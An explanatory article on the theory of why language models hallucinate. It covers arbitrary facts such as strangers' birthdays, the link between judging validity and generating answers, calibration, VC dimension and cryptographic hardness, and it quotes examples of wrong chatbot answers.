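# Why language models cannot tell right answers from wrong ones on facts without a pattern, and what a trigram model shows about it

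## What a language model does when it answers a factual question

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given a question, it assigns a probability to every possible response and draws one at random according to those probabilities. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on large language models. They rarely misspell a word, but they sometimes state false facts just as fluently, which researchers call hallucinations. The computer scientists Adam Tauman Kalai and Santosh Vempala, with several co-authors, have developed an explanation that starts with facts that follow no rule, such as a stranger's birthday. A model that has not stored such a fact has no basis for preferring the right answer to the wrong ones, so if it gives a date for the birthday, the date will usually be wrong.

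*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example, which is Kalai's birthday. On 11 May 2025, the researchers used the DeepSeek app to ask DeepSeek-V3, a model with 600 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), for the day and month, but only if it was known. In three separate attempts, the model answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three are wrong, because Kalai was born in autumn. The researchers also asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title and year, all of them wrong. ChatGPT named the right university, but DeepSeek named Harvard and Llama named MIT.

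### From a prompt to a response

The text that a user gives a language model is called the prompt. The model computes a probability for each word that could follow the prompt (strictly, for each token, which may be a word or a piece of one). The software draws a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), describes this process and gives the example of asking who wrote *The Origin of Species*. "Charles" should get a high probability as the first word of the answer, and once the software has added it, "Darwin" should get a high probability as the second.

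Multiplying these word probabilities gives the probability of the whole response. If the model gives "Charles" 0.9 and then "Darwin" 0.95, the answer "Charles Darwin" has a probability of 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that a next-word predictor and a probability distribution over whole texts are therefore mathematically equivalent, ignoring the computation required. This equivalence bears on the popular view that models give false answers because they write one word at a time, which Kalai and colleagues reject as a statistical explanation because human speakers also produce one word at a time. In that view, a model that has produced "Adam Kalai was born on" has to finish the sentence somehow. Kalai and colleagues do allow that a particular model design may add errors of its own.

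A candidate answer is any plausible response to the question, right or wrong. For a birthday there are 365 candidates, leaving out 29 February. The model can also abstain by giving a response such as "I don't know", which makes no claim about the date. Asking for a fixed format simplifies the counting because each date then has only one spelling. In ordinary questions, the same answer can be worded in several ways. A model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris" or "It's Paris", so the probability of the answer is the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, estimate that sum by asking the same question many times, having a second model reduce each response to a short answer, and counting how often each answer comes up.

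Although three tries are few, getting three different dates suggests that no single date held most of the probability. If a model gave one date a probability of 0.9, three independent draws would all differ less than 3% of the time, since at most one of them could land on that date. If the model spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, three draws would all differ more than 99% of the time. Getting the same date three times is weaker evidence that one date held most of the probability. An operator can set the software to take the most probable word at every step instead of drawing one, and it would then return the same date on every try, even if that date were wrong and only slightly more probable than the rest.

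### Base models and further training

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In the first, called pretraining, they adjust the model to give higher probability to the words that actually come next in a very large collection of text. The result is a base model. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the plain-language companion to the research paper, stresses that no statement in this text is labeled true or false. The training data consist only of examples of fluent language.

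A base model continues text, so if it is given a question followed by "A:", the likely continuation is an answer. To turn it into a model that people can talk to, developers train it further on instructions paired with suitable responses. They then usually apply reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of responses that earn a high score, often from human raters. One aim of this further training is to reduce falsehoods, partly by making the model more likely to abstain when it would otherwise guess.

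The theorems about unavoidable error concern base models. The model behind the DeepSeek app had been trained further, so its three dates illustrate the kind of error the theory predicts but do not test the theory. This matters because further training changes the model's probabilities. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning that their probabilities match how often the answers are right, and that later training worsens this match even where it improves accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues found a similar loss on open-ended questions, in models with half a billion to 70 billion parameters.

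### Hallucinations and errors

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word "hallucination" to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers working on summaries then applied it to anything the source document did not support, even if it was true. It can also mean a false statement about the world, so an answer can be a hallucination in one sense and not in another. Suppose a user supplies a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. The reply is correct about the real world, but it is a hallucination when judged against the passage.

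Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination" for a plausible falsehood. The word "plausible" excludes nonsense such as 45-13 given as a birthday, which is not a date. Confidence plays no part in the formal definition, although OpenAI describes hallucinations as confident. A model that gives a wrong date a probability of 1/365 and then outputs it has hallucinated, just as it would have if the probability were 0.9. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses a narrower word for cases like the birthday, "confabulation", which covers answers that a model gives without enough knowledge to support them and that are arbitrary or mutually inconsistent when someone repeats the question.

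Kalai and colleagues divide the set of all plausible texts into a set V of valid texts, which includes "I don't know", and a set E of errors. Their main theorem holds for any such division, so E might contain misspelt greetings, miscounted letters or false birthdays. This generality is useful because the same theory then has to account for errors that models seldom make, such as bad spelling, as well as those they make often.

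The error rate is the probability that a response drawn from the model belongs to E, averaged over prompts. Write μ(c) for how often prompt c comes up and p̂(r | c) for the probability that the model gives to response r after that prompt. Then

err = Σ μ(c) · p̂(r | c), summed over all pairs (c, r) in E.

Suppose three out of four prompts ask for Albert Einstein's birthday, and the model gives the right date a probability of 1. The fourth asks for a stranger's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. The error rate is then ¼ × 364/365, or just under 25%, all of it from the question about the stranger. The definition is crude in one respect, as its inventors acknowledge, because it counts a long biography with one wrong date as an error just like a wholly invented one.

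They also assume that the training text contains no errors. Real training text is full of mistakes and half-truths that models repeat, but if the theory allowed false training text, a sceptic could blame it for every false answer. Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) explain in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, the notes of a lecture that Kalai gave at MIT, that the purpose is to show that noise in the data is not the only source of hallucination. If a model must produce falsehoods even after learning only from true statements, then cleaning the data cannot be a complete cure. Kalai and colleagues expect real, noisy text to push error rates higher, in which case their minimum would still hold. They do not treat this formally, though it is hard to see why adding falsehoods to the text would generally make a model more truthful.

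### Models that make no errors

Not every language model must make errors. A program that answers "I don't know" to every prompt makes none, and neither does one that repeats a randomly chosen training document word for word, if the training text is free of errors. A model whose probabilities exactly matched the source of the text would never err either, but Kalai and colleagues note that building one would take a prohibitive amount of data. They also describe a more practical design that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator and declines to answer anything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Kalai and Vempala had already warned that their own earlier result did not mean hallucination was inevitable in general.

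A proof therefore has to give a reason for excluding these models, and the reason is the purpose of pretraining. A base model is supposed to approximate the whole distribution from which its training text came, including the large part that the text doesn't contain. The program that always abstains gives no probability to anything else people write, and the program that repeats its training text gives none to true sentences missing from that text, so both are useless as predictors of language. The MIT lecture notes by Kalai and colleagues describe a scale with the permanent abstainer, as a model with no training, at one end and a perfect match to the distribution at the other. Real models, which are trained on a finite amount of data, lie between the two, where errors appear.

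The 2025 theorem covers every base model, including the degenerate ones, but the minimum error rate it guarantees shrinks as the model's calibration gets worse. For a model that always answers "I don't know", the amount subtracted for poor calibration is close to 1, as long as few training examples give that answer, so the theorem guarantees no minimum error rate. The argument therefore depends on the claim that ordinary pretraining produces models that are close to calibrated.

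Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found a simpler way to separate models that hallucinate from those that don't, working in the earlier framework of Kalai and Vempala, which has no prompts. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training data. If every training statement is true, a false statement must come from outside the training data, so a model that never innovates never hallucinates. This is why the repeating program doesn't hallucinate. Conversely, if true statements are a tiny fraction of all possible statements, and every unseen statement is equally likely to be true given the training data, then a model that innovates will, with high probability, hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated.

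The argument depends mostly on the second assumption, and whether that assumption is reasonable depends on the kind of fact. It is close to true for strangers' birthdays but fails badly for arithmetic. Kalai and Vempala give the example 572 < 120523, which a model may never have seen but can still get right by applying a rule. A model that has learned the rule can produce endless new statements of this sort without error. A new statement risks being false when no rule connects it to what the model has seen.

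### Three versions of the argument

Kalai and Vempala circulated their paper in 2023 and published it at STOC 2024, a leading conference on theoretical computer science. They considered a model that writes without a prompt, in a world where each document states at most one such fact, and derived a minimum rate of hallucination for calibrated models. In September 2025 they released the broader paper that contains the birthday example, with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI, where Kalai had moved from Microsoft Research. The four added prompts and abstentions, related generating false answers to the task of telling valid answers from invalid ones, and argued that the usual tests of language models reward guessing. *Nature* published a revised version on 22 April 2026 under the title *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which puts the argument about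 testing first.

Two of the causes of error that the 2025 paper lists are easy to confuse. In the first, the fact is arbitrary, meaning that it follows no pattern. A model cannot infer Kalai's birthday from anything else it learns about him, and a larger or cleverer model trained on the same text could not infer it either. A system can only store such a fact or look it up. In the second, a pattern exists, but the model cannot represent it or has fitted it badly. Kalai and colleagues call this a poor model. Their example is the trigram model, which predicts each word from only the two words before it. It cannot tell whether a sentence that began with "She" should end in "her mind" or "his mind", even though "She" is in the prompt.

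## Facts that follow from no pattern

Nothing else about Kalai determines his birthday. To prove theorems about facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues had to specify exactly what a model can infer, so they described a random process that first generates the facts and then generates text about them.

### The definition of an arbitrary fact

Before anything random happens, the definition fixes four things:

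- how often each prompt c comes up, μ(c)
- a set R_c of possible answers to that prompt
- an abstention, "I don't know"
- a probability α_c that the source of the training text answers the prompt at all

Then, independently for each prompt c, one right answer a_c is drawn uniformly at random from R_c. From then on, the source responds to c with a_c with probability α_c and with "I don't know" otherwise, so it never gives a wrong answer. For a birthday, R_c holds the 365 dates, of which 364 are errors.

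The details of the definition rule out every kind of clue to the right answer. Because all the answers in R_c are equally likely, the question contains no hint. Because the draws are independent, the answers to other questions don't help either. Twins would break this condition, since one twin's birthday usually reveals the other's. Because α_c is fixed before the draw, how often a person's birthday is mentioned gives no clue to its date. If people born on Christmas Day talked about their birthdays more than others do, a person's silence would be slight evidence against 25 December. The definition also assumes that each answer has only one wording, and Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where there are several.

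The earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala has no questions in it, so it needs a different definition. Its basic unit is the "factoid", a plausible statement that may be true or false. One of their examples is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday because of the good reviews. A world has "regular facts" if, given the training data, every factoid missing from the data has the same probability of being true:

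Pr[y is true | data] = Pr[y′ is true | data], for all unseen y and y′.

Das and Srivastava rely on this same condition for their result about innovation.

A table of birthdays meets the 2025 definition but breaks this stricter condition as soon as the data include one person's date. If the data include Ana's birthday, 4 January, the unseen statement "Ana was born on 5 January" has no chance of being true, while "Ben was born on 5 January" still has a chance of 1 in 365. Kalai and Vempala therefore also allow a looser condition, in which no unseen statement may be more than r times as likely to be true as the average unseen statement. An r of 2 is enough if the data include half the people's birthdays, but r has to be about 10 if they include nine in ten. The guaranteed error rate falls as r grows. The 2025 definition avoids the problem by grouping statements into questions, so that a date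 for Ana is compared only with other dates for Ana.

Both definitions exclude what Kalai and Vempala call systematic facts, which follow from a rule, as in arithmetic. A single topic can include both arbitrary and systematic facts. Most facts about people's lunches are arbitrary, but some people eat the same lunch in the same place every day. Kalai and Vempala call them "predictable eaters" and leave them out, because a model could learn their habits and make fewer errors about them.

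### Drawing the answer after training

If the training data don't contain the answer to a question, and the answer is independent of everything they do contain, training produces the same model whatever the answer is. One can therefore calculate error rates as if the right answer were picked at random after training. Kalai and colleagues call this the "key trick" of their proof.

A card game shows why the change of order is harmless. When a player guesses a dealer's face-down card, the chance of being right is 1 in 52, whether the dealer picks the card before or after the guess. Kalai and Vempala had used the same device on a larger scale. They imagined drawing the training data first, then drawing the facts of the world from those the data left possible.

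The error rate now takes one line of algebra. Suppose there are m candidate answers and the trained model gives them probabilities q₁, q₂, …, q_m, which add up to 1. Candidate i turns out to be right with probability 1/m, and in that case the model gives the right answer with probability q_i. So

Pr(right) = q₁/m + q₂/m + … + q_m/m = 1/m,

and the expected error rate is 1 − 1/m. That is 1/2 for two candidates, 3/4 for four, and 364/365, or 99.7%, for a birthday. More computing power or a better design can change the individual q's, but their sum stays at 1, and only the sum affects the result.

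If the model abstains with probability a, the q's add up to 1 − a, and the expected error rate becomes (1 − a)(1 − 1/m). A model that abstains half the time on strangers' birthdays gives a wrong date just under 50% of the time. Abstaining reduces the number of wrong dates, but 364 in 365 of the dates the model does give are still wrong. Kalai and colleagues construct a model that behaves this way. It stores every answer it saw in training. On the remaining prompts, it abstains as often as the source does and otherwise picks a candidate at random.

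The result holds equally for a model that spreads its probability and for one that bets. Suppose one model gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, while another gives 15 June a probability of 1 for every stranger. The spreading model has a 364 in 365 chance of error on each stranger. The betting model is certain to be right about strangers born on 15 June and certain to be wrong about everyone else. Averaged over the possible birthdays, both have an error rate of 364/365. (Training favours spreading, but that makes no difference to this average.)

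A model can score above its average by luck, but probably not far above it when there are many questions. Asked about 1,000 strangers, the betting model gets two or three right on average, and it has less than one chance in a thousand of getting ten or more. Kalai and colleagues make this precise with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent random quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. The inequality is useful only if no single question left unanswered in the training data makes up a large share of the prompts. They show that this is very likely, because a common question would almost certainly have appeared with an answer in the training data.

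A model fails on birthdays because its probabilities have no connection to the right answers, and this can happen even when the probabilities are very unequal. The model might give 1 January 30% for one stranger and 15 June 40% for another, but if these preferences have nothing to do with when the strangers were born, it will still be right only once in 365 times on average. Equal probabilities also guarantee failure, even on questions that follow a rule. A model that gave equal probability to four candidate answers for 2 + 2 would be wrong three times in four.

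The calculation assumes that the training data leave every candidate date equally likely. It doesn't matter that real birthdays aren't drawn at random, or that Kalai's was settled long before anyone trained a language model. Real births are not spread perfectly evenly over the year, so always naming the most common birthday would be right very slightly more often than 1 time in 365.

### Why examples teach grammar but not birthdays

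Kalai and colleagues give an analogy in OpenAI's plain-language explainer. With millions of photos labelled "cat" or "dog", a program can learn to tell cats from dogs. If the labels were the pets' birthdays instead, every program would make errors, however advanced it was. The labels are correct in both cases, but the birthdays of pets in old photos don't help a program work out the birthday of a pet in a new one, unless the new photo contains a clue, such as a date on a picture of a newborn puppy.

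The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, from learning theory, measures this difference. It applies to a family of rules that each label statements true or false. The family "shatters" a set of statements if, for every possible way of labelling them, some rule in the family produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the family shatters.

Three people, Ana, Ben and Cleo, could each have been born on 1 May or 2 May. A rule here is a table that gives each person one of these dates, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules. The statements to label are that Ana was born on 1 May, that Ben was, and that Cleo was. If all three are true, the table has 1 May in every row. If only Ben's is false, his row changes to 2 May. Each of the eight ways to label the statements has its own table, so the family of rules shatters the set of statements. The labels for Ana and Ben therefore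 don't help with Cleo's, because they leave two tables that give her different birthdays.

No set of four statements works, because at least two would give different dates for the same person and could not both be true. The VC dimension is therefore 3. The same reasoning shows that with 365 dates, the dimension equals the number of people, however many there are. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) makes the corresponding point about independent yes-or-no facts, each of which a model has to memorise separately.

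A voting age is a different kind of rule, under which everyone above some unknown age may vote. No such rule lets a 20-year-old vote and bars a 30-year-old, so the family of voting ages cannot shatter any set of two people, and its VC dimension is 1. Once we learn that a 20-year-old may vote, we know that everyone older may too.

Grammar is more like the voting age than the birthday table. In the notes of the MIT lecture, Kalai and colleagues explain that grammar has a shorter description and a lower VC dimension. A short description keeps the dimension low because it limits the number of possible rules, and shattering d statements takes at least 2^d rules. A set of a million possible grammars therefore has a VC dimension of at most 19, while a table of a million people's birthdays has a VC dimension of a million. The number of examples needed in the worst case grows roughly in proportion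 to the dimension, so a learner can learn the grammar from a modest sample but needs something close to a complete list to learn the birthdays.

Repetition accounts for some of the success that OpenAI's explainer credits to patterns. The explainer counts spelling among the things that follow consistent patterns, but no rule of English predicts the spelling of "colonel", or "went" as the past tense of "go". Models get these right because the words appear very often in the training text.

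### Capitals, first names and acronyms

National capitals show that a model can know arbitrary facts. A model can't infer from any rule that Australia's capital is Canberra rather than Sydney, and the most obvious clue, city size, favors Sydney. Yet Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, observe that models rarely get capitals wrong, because every capital appears repeatedly in the training data. The argument about drawing the answer after training doesn't apply to capitals, since the model was trained on the answers. The overall number of errors to expect therefore depends on how often arbitrary facts are missing from the training data.

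Seeing a fact in training is not always enough, because the model also needs room to store it. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) studies this problem with "random facts", a randomly chosen set of true claims among many plausible ones. A model can only check whether a claim belongs to the set. In *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) use the same set-up and assume the model sees every true claim in training. They prove that if the model retains R bits per fact and accepts all the true claims, it must also accept at least a fraction 2^−R of the false ones. At five bits per fact, that is at least one false claim in 32. The result holds in the limit as the share of claims that are true approaches zero. Lack of room would hardly matter for some 200 capitals, but it could matter for the birthdays of everyone who has ever had an obituary.

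A first name can make a birthday partly predictable. To simplify, suppose everyone named May was born in May. A model that has learned this can choose from just 31 dates, so its expected error rate on a new person named May is 30/31, or 96.8%, compared with 364/365 for a model that hasn't. It is still nearly always wrong, but it is right almost twelve times as often. The date within the month is still arbitrary, so the definition still applies, with 31 possible answers instead of 365.

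Clues are usually weaker than that, and with a weak clue it starts to matter how the model distributes its probability. If the data make candidate i right with probability π_i, the model's chance of being right is

π₁q₁ + π₂q₂ + … + π_mq_m,

which can never exceed the largest π. Suppose only half of all Mays were born in May, with the rest spread evenly over the other 334 dates. A model that always names the same date in May is right 1.6% of the time. A model whose probabilities match the true ones is right only 0.9% of the time. With no clue at all, the two strategies would do equally well.

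Acronyms mix pattern and arbitrariness in another way. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", and DeepSeek "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three are wrong, and one real expansion is the Production Guild of Great Britain.

The letters are a clue, because the words of the answer should begin with P, G, G and B. The answers from ChatGPT and DeepSeek fit this pattern, but Claude's didn't. In the MIT lecture notes, Kalai and colleagues report that an earlier Claude model gave both "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau", an invented name that fits the letters, and the Pacific Gas and Electric Company, a real company with the wrong initials. Even with only 50 plausible words for each letter, there are 50⁴, or 6.25 million, expansions that fit. Some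 are likelier than others, since "GB" often means Great Britain, but a model that has never seen the right one has little chance of producing it.

PGGB also does not quite fit the definition, which allows only one right answer, because an acronym can stand for several things. If k of the m candidates are right, and those k are chosen at random, the expected error rate is 1 − k/m. Three real organisations called PGGB would triple the chance of a lucky guess, but with millions of candidates that chance would still be tiny.

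### Answers that only look random

A high error rate is not enough to show that a fact is arbitrary, since a poor model can produce one too. Someone guessing blindly at the thousandth decimal of pi will be wrong nine times in ten, just as they would be with the last digit of a stranger's phone number. Only the digit of pi can be calculated, and the calculation is short.

Kalai and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a rule exists but no efficient method can apply it without a secret key. Two people share the key. The sender uses it to turn a message into scrambled text, called the ciphertext, and the receiver uses it to recover the message. Suppose someone picks a message at random from a set M, encrypts it, and asks a language model, "What is the decryption of h?", where h is the ciphertext. Exactly one message is right, and anyone with the key can find it at once. If the encryption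 is secure, no efficient method can find the message without the key, or even tell a true pair of message and ciphertext from a mismatched one.

The theorem measures security by how well a method can sort such pairs when half are true and half are mismatched. Guessing mislabels half of them. A method "β-breaks" the encryption if it mislabels at most a share (1 − β)/2, so β = 0 corresponds to guessing and β = 1 to perfect sorting. If a language model's probabilities cannot be used to β-break the encryption, the model gives a wrong decryption with probability at least

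1 − β − 2/(|M| − 1) − δ,

where |M| is the number of possible messages and δ measures how poorly calibrated the model is. With a million messages, β = 0.01 and perfect calibration, the model must be wrong about 99% of the time. That is close to what the formula for arbitrary facts would give, although every answer follows from a rule.

The errors have a different cause, however. One cannot imagine drawing the message after training, because the ciphertext in the prompt already depends on it. If the training data contained enough messages paired with their ciphertexts, a computer with unlimited time could try every key until it found one that fitted them all, and then decrypt everything else. But no amount of computing could recover a birthday that the data contain no information about. Kalai and colleagues therefore treat encryption as a case of computational hardness, separate from arbitrary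 facts. Their result also depends on the encryption being secure. If a model found a practical way to break it, β would rise towards 1 and the guaranteed error rate would fall to zero.

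## How failing to judge answers leads to giving wrong ones

The encryption theorem depends on how well a model's probabilities separate true pairs of message and ciphertext from mismatched ones. Kalai and colleagues define the same kind of task for facts in general, which they call Is-It-Valid. The task is only to label candidate answers right or wrong, whereas a language model ordinarily has to generate an answer. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model whose probabilities fail to separate right candidates from wrong ones must also generate wrong answers unless it abstains, and they derive a minimum error rate.

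### The Is-It-Valid test

Each example in the test is a prompt c paired with a response r. To make one, a tester tosses a fair coin. On heads, the tester draws a prompt with its usual frequency μ(c) and takes a response from the source of the training text, which by assumption never gives a wrong one. On tails, the tester draws a prompt in the same way and picks one of its errors at random, all being equally likely. An example (c, r) therefore has probability

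D(c, r) = μ(c) · p(r | c) / 2 if r is right,

D(c, r) = μ(c) / (2|E_c|) if r is wrong,

where p(r | c) is the probability that the source responds to c with r, and |E_c| is the number of errors available for that prompt. For a stranger's birthday, half the examples give the real date and the other half give one of the 364 wrong ones. If the source sometimes abstains, some of the right examples are abstentions.

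Kalai and Vempala's later paper with Nachum and Zhang illustrates the test with three sets of statements. "Greetings. How can I help?" is valid, and "Greatings. How kan eye help?" is an error. It is true that LADDER has two Ds and false that SPELL has three Ls. It is true that Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1 and false that Colin Merivale's is 8/29. Most readers could label the greetings and letter counts without help, but they would have to look up the birthdays.

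Half the examples are right and half are wrong, so giving every example the same label is correct exactly half the time. If every possible birthday for a stranger appeared equally often instead, someone who knew nothing could label them all "wrong" and be correct 364 times in 365.

The tester uses the probability p̂(r | c) that a language model gives to a candidate answer, rather than asking the model for its opinion. If the probability is above a threshold t, the model counts as accepting the candidate, and otherwise as rejecting it. A false negative is a right answer that the model rejects, and a false positive is a wrong answer that it accepts. The misclassification rate is the share of examples in either group. The probability of a given response is usually easy to compute with a base model, but the theorems would hold even if it were not.

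A model that gives a right and a wrong candidate the same probability must label both the same way. Suppose Ana was born on either 1 May or 2 May, and the model gives each date a probability of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.4 it accepts both dates, and with a threshold of 0.6 it rejects both. Either way it mislabels one date, and since each date makes up half the examples, its misclassification rate is 1/2.

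Unequal probabilities don't help if they have no connection to the right answer. Suppose there are m candidates, the training data contain no information about which is right, and the model accepts k of them. The right answer is equally likely to be any of the m, so the model rejects it with probability (m − k)/m. A randomly chosen wrong answer is also equally likely to be any of the m, once we average over what the right answer might be, so the model accepts it with probability k/m. These two probabilities add up to 1, and each applies to half the examples, so the expected misclassification rate is 1/2 for every k and every threshold. This holds whether the model puts all its probability on 15 June or spreads it evenly. Kalai and colleagues use this result in their proof about arbitrary facts, in the supplement to the *Nature* article.

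### One right answer and no abstention

The mathematics is simplest for something like a multiple-choice exam on which nobody may leave a blank. Every prompt has exactly one right answer, and the model must choose a candidate. Let C be the number of choices, or the smallest number if prompts differ. Then for some threshold t,

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) · err_iiv(t),

where err is the model's error rate and err_iiv(t) is its misclassification rate at that threshold. The inequality holds for any model, whatever its design or training, and it needs no assumption about calibration.

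The proof uses a random threshold, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. If the model gives a candidate a probability of 0.3, the candidate passes when the threshold is below 0.3, which happens 30% of the time. In general, the chance that the model accepts a candidate equals the chance that it would give that candidate as its answer. This equality links judging to answering, and the remaining steps of the proof are routine.

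A false negative is a right answer that the model rejects. For a prompt c with right answer a_c, this happens with probability 1 − p̂(a_c | c). Since the model cannot abstain, this is also the probability that it answers the prompt wrongly. Its average over prompts is the error rate, err. Right answers make up half the examples, so the expected rate of false negatives is err/2.

To test for false positives, the tester picks one of the |E_c| wrong answers at random. The probability that the model accepts it is the average probability the model gives those answers, which is their total probability divided by |E_c|. Every prompt has at least C − 1 wrong answers, so the acceptance probability averaged over prompts is at most err/(C − 1). Wrong answers make up half of the examples, so the expected false positive rate is at most err/(2(C − 1)).

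Adding the two gives

average err_iiv(t) ≤ err/2 + err/(2(C − 1)) = err · C/(2(C − 1)),

and rearranging gives

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) · average err_iiv(t).

At least one threshold has a misclassification rate no higher than the average across thresholds, and the theorem holds for that threshold.

A model with no information meets the bound exactly. With two choices, it gives each a probability of 1/2. Any threshold below 1/2 makes it accept both, and any other threshold makes it reject both, so its misclassification rate is always 1/2. The theorem then gives a minimum error rate of 2 × (1 − 1/2) × 1/2 = 1/2, which is how often random guessing is wrong. With four choices, the model gives each a probability of 1/4, and its misclassification rate is again 1/2. The minimum error rate is then 2 × (1 − 1/4) × 1/2 = 3/4, which again matches random guessing.

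The theorem gives a weaker bound for a model that assigns right answers more probability than wrong ones. Suppose that on every four-choice question a model assigns 70% probability to the right answer and 10% to each wrong one, so its error rate is 30%. Under a random threshold, it has false negatives on 15% of examples and false positives on 5%, for an average misclassification rate of 20%. The formula with this average gives the error rate, 2 × (1 − 1/4) × 20% = 30%, as it always does when every question has the same number of choices. But at a threshold of 0.5 the model labels every candidate correctly, and the theorem then implies only that the error rate is at least zero. So although failing the Is-It-Valid test at every threshold implies that a model gives wrong answers, a model can pass the test perfectly and still answer wrongly 30% of the time.

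A commenter on Hacker News objected to the OpenAI explainer by Kalai and colleagues, arguing that the random draw is at fault and the model itself does not hallucinate, because a model that spreads its probability evenly over the dates has represented its ignorance correctly. The draw does cause the errors in the 70% example, where always taking the most probable candidate would remove every error. But when the probability is spread evenly over 365 birthdays, no way of choosing a date has more than a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Using the probabilities differently could then help only by letting the model abstain, which an exam that doesn't allow blank answers rules out.

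### The best model in a family and the trained model

The theorem as it appears in the main text of the 2025 paper, and in the methods section of the *Nature* article, uses a different misclassification rate. For a language model of a given design, Kalai and colleagues take every setting of the parameters θ together with every threshold t, and call the resulting family of classifiers G. They then define

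opt(G) = the smallest value of Pr[g(x) ≠ f(x)] for any g in G,

where x is an example from the test and f(x) is its true label. In words, opt is the misclassification rate of the best judge that one could get from this design by any means, including setting the parameters by hand with all the answers available. The theorem is then

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) · opt(G).

The quantity comes from agnostic learning, a branch of learning theory that doesn't assume any rule in the family is correct. In a standard illustration, points inside a circle are labelled "+", points outside it are labelled "−", and the learner may draw only one straight line to separate them. No line separates them perfectly. The share of points that the best line mislabels is opt, and more examples cannot reduce it.

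The version with the model's own misclassification rate appears in the appendix of the 2025 paper and in the *Nature* supplement.

The trained model belongs to the family, so its rate is at least opt, and the theorem with opt follows.

The difference matters most for arbitrary facts. If Ana, Ben and Cleo each have two possible birthdays, there are eight possible tables of their birthdays. A model with enough parameters can represent all eight. With its parameters set to the true table, it labels every candidate correctly, so opt is zero and the theorem with opt guarantees only that the error rate is at least zero. But if the training data leave out the three birthdays, training has no way to identify that setting. The trained model's misclassification rate then averages 1/2 over the eight tables, at every threshold, so the stronger version gives an expected error rate of at least 1/2.

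A high opt therefore points to a design that cannot represent the pattern, as with the trigram model. If opt is zero but the trained model's misclassification rate is high, the design is not the cause. The model may have fitted a learnable pattern badly, or the training data may not have contained the answer. The misclassification rate alone cannot distinguish these, because a model that never saw a person's birthday in its training data and one that failed to learn simple arithmetic can both have a rate of 1/2.

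### When the model may abstain

The proof for exams without blanks fails if "I don't know" is a valid response. It assumed that any probability not assigned to the right answer goes to wrong ones, but some of it may now go to abstaining. In a talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala noted that the rough version of the result (a model that can't distinguish valid from invalid text will hallucinate) is false for a model that always abstains.

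The general theorem deals with this by subtracting two terms:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − k/K − δ.

Here k is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt, and K is the smallest number of possible errors for any prompt. The threshold is now fixed at 1/K. For birthdays, k is 2, for the right date and "I don't know", and K is 364. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model's responses have a probability above the threshold and how often the source's responses do. Both use the probabilities that the model assigns.

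The proof of the general theorem treats responses above and below the threshold of 1/K separately. A wrong response to prompt c above the threshold appears in the test with probability μ(c)/(2|E_c|), which is at most μ(c)/(2K). The model produces it with probability greater than μ(c)/K, because its probability given the prompt is above 1/K. The model therefore gives this wrong response at least twice as often as the test includes it. Summing over all such responses shows that the model's error rate above the threshold is at least twice the false positive rate.

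Calibration gives a lower bound on the errors below the threshold. Let p(B) be the share of the source's responses that lie at or below the threshold. These responses are all right but the model rejects them, so they are the false negatives, and their rate is p(B)/2 because the source supplies half the examples. By the definition of δ, the model gives responses at or below the threshold with probability at least p(B) − δ. Each prompt has at most k valid responses, and each of those at or below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/K, so valid responses account for at most k/K of this probability. The rest, at least p(B) − δ − k/K, must be errors. Adding the errors above the threshold gives the theorem.

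*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* says the calibration assumption forces a model to put probability on possible facts it has not seen. This happens in the below-threshold part of the proof. If the source often states birthdays that the model has no reason to favour, a calibrated model has to state unfavoured dates about as often, and nearly all the dates it states this way are wrong.

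The term k/K allows for valid statements that are too rare to reach the threshold. In the MIT lecture notes, Kalai and colleagues check the formula on a perfect model, whose probabilities equal those of the source. Its error rate and δ are both zero, yet it can still misclassify valid statements. Suppose there are 1,000 valid statements and a million errors, with no prompts, so the threshold is one in a million. Any valid statement rarer than that is misclassified as an error. Together, such statements make up at most 0.1% of the source's text, which adds at most 0.05% to the misclassification rate. The formula doubles this to at most 0.1%, then subtracts k/K, which is also 0.1%.

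The factor of 2 cannot be much larger, because the misclassification rate on facts that nobody could learn is near 1/2, and doubling it already gives an error rate of nearly 100%.

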